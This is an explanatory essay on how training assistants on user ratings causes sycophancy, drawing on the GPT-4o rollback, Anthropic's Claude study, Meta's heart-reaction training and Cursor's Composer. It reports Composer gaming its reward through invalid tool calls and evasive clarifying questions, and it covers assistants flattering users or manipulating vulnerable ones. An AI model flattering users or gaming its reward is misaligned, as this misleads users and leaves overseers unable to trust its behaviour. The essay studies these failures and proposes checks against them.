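Suppose 10,000 people show an assistant a business plan with a serious flaw. Half get a candid answer that points out the flaw, and 60% of them are pleased. The other half get a flattering answer, and 80% of them are pleased. Pleased users rate 4% of answers and displeased users 1%.

| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 120 | 160 |
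| Thumbs-down | 20 | 10 |
| Thumbs-up share | 86% | 94% |
| Share after weighting by rating rate | 60% | 80% |

Inverse propensity weighting counts each thumbs-up 25 times and each thumbs-down 100 times, which in this case recovers exactly what all 10,000 people thought. But the flattering answer's lead grows from 8 points to 20, so a company that trains on the corrected ratings has even more reason to reward flattery. Morandi and Viswanathan's method has the same limit, because it treats a thumbs-up as a report that the answer was good.

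To find out which fault is present, the company needs two more measurements. It can survey a random sample of users, following up with those who don't reply, and have subject experts judge the same answers.

| Fault | Thumbs-up share | Approval among a random sample of users | Approval by informed reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative ratings | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Flattery | 90% | 90% | 70% |
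| Both | 90% | 80% | 70% |

Weighting can close a gap between the ratings of users who chose to rate and those of a random sample of users. To close a gap between the random sample and the reviewers, the company has to change what it rewards. It could train on the reviewers' judgements, ask users again once they know how the assistant's advice turned out, or keep approval from outweighing accuracy. But reviewers can misjudge what a user wanted, so someone should read the answers on which users and reviewers disagree before attributing the gap to flattery.

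### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of this kind is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check. It says the thumbs data probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

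OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial, but such changes can still fail in combination. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while predicted approval scores them 0.5 and 0.9. Each of three changes moves 15% of the total weight from the primary signal to approval. With one change, the candid answer scores higher, 0.755 to 0.645. With all three, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.735 to 0.665.

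The finished model did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* and report that people given this version were also more likely to come back daily. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy.

Some expert testers had doubts, but the two accounts differ on how specific these were. OpenAI writes that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and opened an internal channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees' account is right, OpenAI had identified the problem before the release but had no measurement of it to weigh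 against the A/B test results. In either case, OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the version it restored, from late March, was sycophantic too. OpenAI kept it because it didn't want to lose gains in maths, science and coding.

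OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

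### How far selection explains the failure

Selection may have contributed, since few ChatGPT answers get a rating and people who have just received a compliment may be more likely to give one. But the A/B test also covered people who never rate answers. OpenAI can see whether each user in the test returns, and by the employees' account, the flattering version did better on that measure too. In the three-week trial of a sycophantic assistant described earlier, participants also felt more understood by it, and the researchers asked all of them.

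Most of the problem therefore probably came from what users liked and how much weight OpenAI gave those preferences. OpenAI didn't say in either post who gave ratings or how much weight the thumbs signal had, so outsiders can't calculate how much of the problem was due to selection.

Selection may have mattered more in the choice of test questions. OpenAI says one of its biggest lessons was how many people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. If, for example, personal advice makes up 2% of the test questions but 10% of actual use, the company should count each such question five times. This weighting would have helped only if OpenAI had scored the answers for flattery.

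An average can also hide harm to a few people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that after August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, an A/B test with 50,000 people would include about 35 such users. A model could seriously harm all 35 without visibly changing the average rating.

The complaints after the release also came from a selected group. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe them as coming from OpenAI's most vocal users, who are unlikely to be typical. Those users noticed a real fault, but a company that judged its models only by public complaints would have a different selection problem.

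### Approval at the time and regret afterwards

Anthropic's 2026 study of Claude conversations illustrates the difference between approval and benefit. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave more thumbs-ups than usual to conversations in which Claude risked distorting their beliefs, value judgements or actions. They also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user regretting a message Claude had written for them.

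| What the conversation contained | Thumbs-up rate compared with all rated conversations |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe risk of distortion | Higher |
| Signs that the user had acted, or judged something, against their own values | Much lower |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Higher |

The timing of the rating seems to matter. Someone who likes a message drafted by Claude may change their mind after sending it. Anthropic describes a pattern in which people rate conversations favourably at the time but poorly once they appear to have acted on them. A company could ask for a second rating some weeks later. This wouldn't reveal the problem when people have come to believe a conspiracy theory, because they still approve of the conversation that persuaded them. The company would have to check the claims made in those conversations.

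Reports of regret are also subject to selection. Sharma and colleagues point out that people may never return to the conversation to say that the advice went badly. In about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, they found signs that the user had taken a harmful action in 0.018% and adopted a false belief in 0.048%. They consider both figures probable lower bounds.

Each rating applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less compliant Claude. The pattern held across all topics, so topic alone is unlikely to explain it, but the data cover only people who chose to rate.

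The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025. One possible reason is that better models produce fewer complaints about failed tasks. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are risky and another 300 are complaints about failed tasks. If a new model halves the complaints, the risky share rises from 5% to 5.9%, even though the number of risky conversations stays the same. Sharma and colleagues list this explanation alongside changes in users and in the model, and say they can't separate these explanations.

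They also tested whether a reward model would pass users' preference for disempowering answers on to the assistant. They wrote 360 prompts likely to elicit such answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and selected the answers scored highest by a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as randomly chosen ones. Training a reward model on several goals may therefore avoid the strong preference seen in the thumbs data, but this one didn't discourage disempowering answers either. Because the prompts were artificial, the result is weak evidence of how often the problem arises in ordinary use.

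### Training on hearts at Meta

The system in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, the Meta study whose live test is described in the section on randomized comparisons, has both faults. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on one million answers from the Meta AI chatbot, of which 100,000 had received a Love reaction. They labelled those answers 1 and the rest 0, so they treated no reaction as a lack of approval.

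Users leave a heart only if they are pleased and also bother to press the button. Suppose a correct answer about taxes pleases 90% of users, and one in 2,000 of those presses the heart. A warm goodbye pleases 60%, and one in 300 of those presses it. The goodbye collects more than four times as many hearts per answer, although it pleases a smaller share of users. In Meta's data, hearts were concentrated in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and users often gave them at the end of a conversation. Weighting could in principle correct this selection effect if Meta knew how likely pleased users were to press the heart in each situation.

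The reward model had two other faults, unrelated to which users gave feedback. It sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because people rarely react warmly to a refusal. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Meta relied on a separate safety reward. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones.

Meta then trained three versions of an assistant with rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, changing only the weight on hearts.

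| Weight on hearts | Hearts in live use | Helpfulness score | Unsafe answers on test prompts | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%, as measured by another reward model that Meta had trained on expert judgements. The assistant's unnecessary goodbyes, though the most visible symptom, explain little of the gain. Messages containing "bye" were about twice as likely as others to get a heart, so raising their share of messages by two percentage points would add only about 2% to the total number of hearts. Han and colleagues found that the main change was a more cheerful tone.

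Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. In Anthropic's study, relationships and lifestyle had the highest rate of moderate or severe risk of any topic, at about 8% of conversations. The two products differ, but the overlap suggests a company should be most suspicious of rising approval in personal conversations.

### Training on live traffic at Cursor

Cursor updates its models much more often. Its code-completion model, Tab, handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain gives a simplified version of its reward, which is 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one they reject and 0 when the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

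$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%.

This reward reduces distracting suggestions, but it creates a new gap in the log, because programmers can't react to suggestions that the model withholds. Suppose suggestions in a rare programming language have a true acceptance rate of 30%, but only one of the first ten users accepts. The average reward for those ten suggestions is −0.15, so training makes such suggestions rarer, and Cursor then collects less of the data that could correct the mistake. Jain doesn't report that this has happened. A company could reduce this risk by showing a small random share of the suggestions that the model would otherwise withhold.

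Composer, Cursor's model for larger coding tasks, also learns from users' reactions, and Jackson and colleagues can release a new version as often as every five hours. As an earlier section described, Composer learned to avoid penalties by making invalid tool calls while Cursor was dropping these from the data. If Composer completes a hard task 20% of the time, and Cursor scores a success +1 and a failure −1, genuine attempts average −0.6, so training makes them less likely. Invalid calls receive no penalty, so they become more likely as genuine attempts become less likely. Once Cursor scored an invalid call −1, a genuine attempt became the better choice.

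In a subtler version, Composer could avoid the risk of a bad edit by asking the user a clarifying question, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made. The share of responses with edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed the trend and changed the reward. In both cases the data were missing not at random, but the model's behaviour rather than the user's determined which data were missing.

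Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real users also makes such tricks easier to catch, because people trying to get work done won't put up with them. This is fairly convincing for code, since a programmer soon finds out whether it runs, but less so for personal advice, where users may never find out that an answer was wrong. In the GPT-4o A/B test, users came back more often despite the flattery.

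### What fresh data solve

Both Cursor models learn mainly from answers the current version has just given, as Tab's training method requires. Jackson and colleagues add that older data would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Fresh data also avoid thin overlap, because the model being trained has just produced the answers itself, so each record can have a weight of one.

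Collecting new feedback doesn't change which users rate responses, which users have left or what users like, so new ratings are as likely to reward flattery as old ones. New feedback also covers only what the current model tends to say. If training has made the model less varied, it will rarely produce the alternatives that the company could learn from.

### How training changes the next log

After release, the newly trained model becomes the logging policy for the next round, and it affects who is still there to rate. Suppose 500 people use an assistant for company and 500 for work, and nobody new joins. People who want company rate 4% of answers and people at work 1%, whether or not they are satisfied. Three versions of the model satisfy them as follows:

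| Model | People who want company | People at work |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 70% | 80% |
| Warm | 80% | 60% |
| Very warm | 90% | 40% |

The company follows the thumbs, and each month half of the dissatisfied users leave.

| Month | Model | Users who want company | Users at work | Thumbs-up share | Satisfied among all current users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neutral | 500 | 500 | 72% | 75% |
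| 2 | Warm | 425 | 450 | 76% | 70% |
| 3 | Very warm | 383 | 360 | 80% | 66% |
| 6 | Very warm | 328 | 123 | 86% | 76% |

In the first three months, the thumbs-up share rises while satisfaction falls. A random survey of current users would reveal the problem during those months, but not by the sixth month. By then, satisfaction among the remaining users is slightly higher than at the start, and they prefer the very warm model, which would satisfy 76% of them, compared with 73% for the neutral one. But more than half of the original users have left, so the remaining users, like the early ratings, do not represent the original user base.

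Empirical evidence for this loop is suggestive at best. Sharma and colleagues think that new Claude models may have changed who uses the product and who rates it, but they can't measure the effect. Some users complained that OpenAI's GPT-5, which was less validating than GPT-4o, was colder. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5%. Some of those users had presumably stayed because they liked GPT-4o's manner. Competition from other assistants is another possible explanation, since the same message described the greatest pressure OpenAI had faced.

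### Checks before a release

Each of these failures suggests a check that the company can make before releasing a model.

| Failure | Check |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o passed every test because none measured flattery | Score flattery on fixed prompts and set a limit in advance |
| Several changes were harmless alone but not together | Repeat every test on the combined model |
| OpenAI overruled its testers' doubts | Turn each doubt into prompts, and have other people compare the old and new answers without knowing which is which |
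| Hearts rose at Meta while helpfulness fell | Set minimum scores for helpfulness, accuracy and safety that approval can't offset |
| Risks were highest in personal conversations | Report results by topic as well as overall |
| Composer avoided penalties by producing unscored answers | Count the answers without a score and compare the number with the current model's |
| Claude users approved of messages that others later regretted sending | Ask a random sample of test users again after a few weeks |
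| A warmer model drove away people at work | Compare return rates for everyone assigned, separately by type of use |

The company can test for flattery without user ratings. It can present the model with 500 flawed plans twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and have it score each from 1 to 10. If the plans average 6 when presented as the user's own and 4 when presented as a stranger's, the model is flattering the user by two points. This test would miss flattery that develops over a long conversation.

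Measuring sycophancy isn't enough if the result doesn't affect what the developer does. In November 2025, xAI quietly gave early builds of Grok 4.1 to a growing share of its users. In blind comparisons, people preferred it to the previous model 64.78% of the time. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) explains that the company also measured sycophancy. The score rose from 0.07 for Grok 4 to 0.19 for one version of Grok 4.1, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy*. xAI published the figures when it released the model, so outsiders could at least see the increase.

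Results by topic are useful because problems can be concentrated in a small part of the traffic. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), as quoted by Willison, reports sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, and calls these two topics exceptions. If conversations about relationships made up 2% of test prompts and the sycophancy rate for them rose from 10% to 25%, the overall rate would rise by only 0.3 percentage points.

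Even grouping test prompts by topic may be too coarse. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reports that training on simulated user feedback can produce harmful behaviour aimed at particular users. The simulation doesn't show how often this happens in real products, but it is a good reason to include test prompts from users who seem vulnerable or eager for agreement as well as from average users.

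The company should also compare each new model with a fixed older one. Suppose the company blocks any release that raises the flattery rate by more than 5 points over the current model. Four successive releases could each add 4 points and pass, raising the rate by 16 points in total. OpenAI had a similar problem with its rollback, because the previous version was already too flattering.

Frequent releases make the slower checks harder. If a company releases a version every five hours and asks users for a second opinion after two weeks, it will have released about 67 newer versions by the time they reply. Cursor runs automated tests on each version before deploying it, which suits faults that appear immediately. To catch slower faults, each week the company could keep one version running for a small random group of users and pause further training if that group's later ratings fall.

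Letting testers block a launch can also delay good releases. Testers know the company's standards unusually well, so they may object to changes that would benefit ordinary users. If their objections are right one time in five and each leads to a week's delay, the company spends five weeks for every bad release it prevents. That seems reasonable for a product with hundreds of millions of users, especially since the company can use the time to build the test it was missing.
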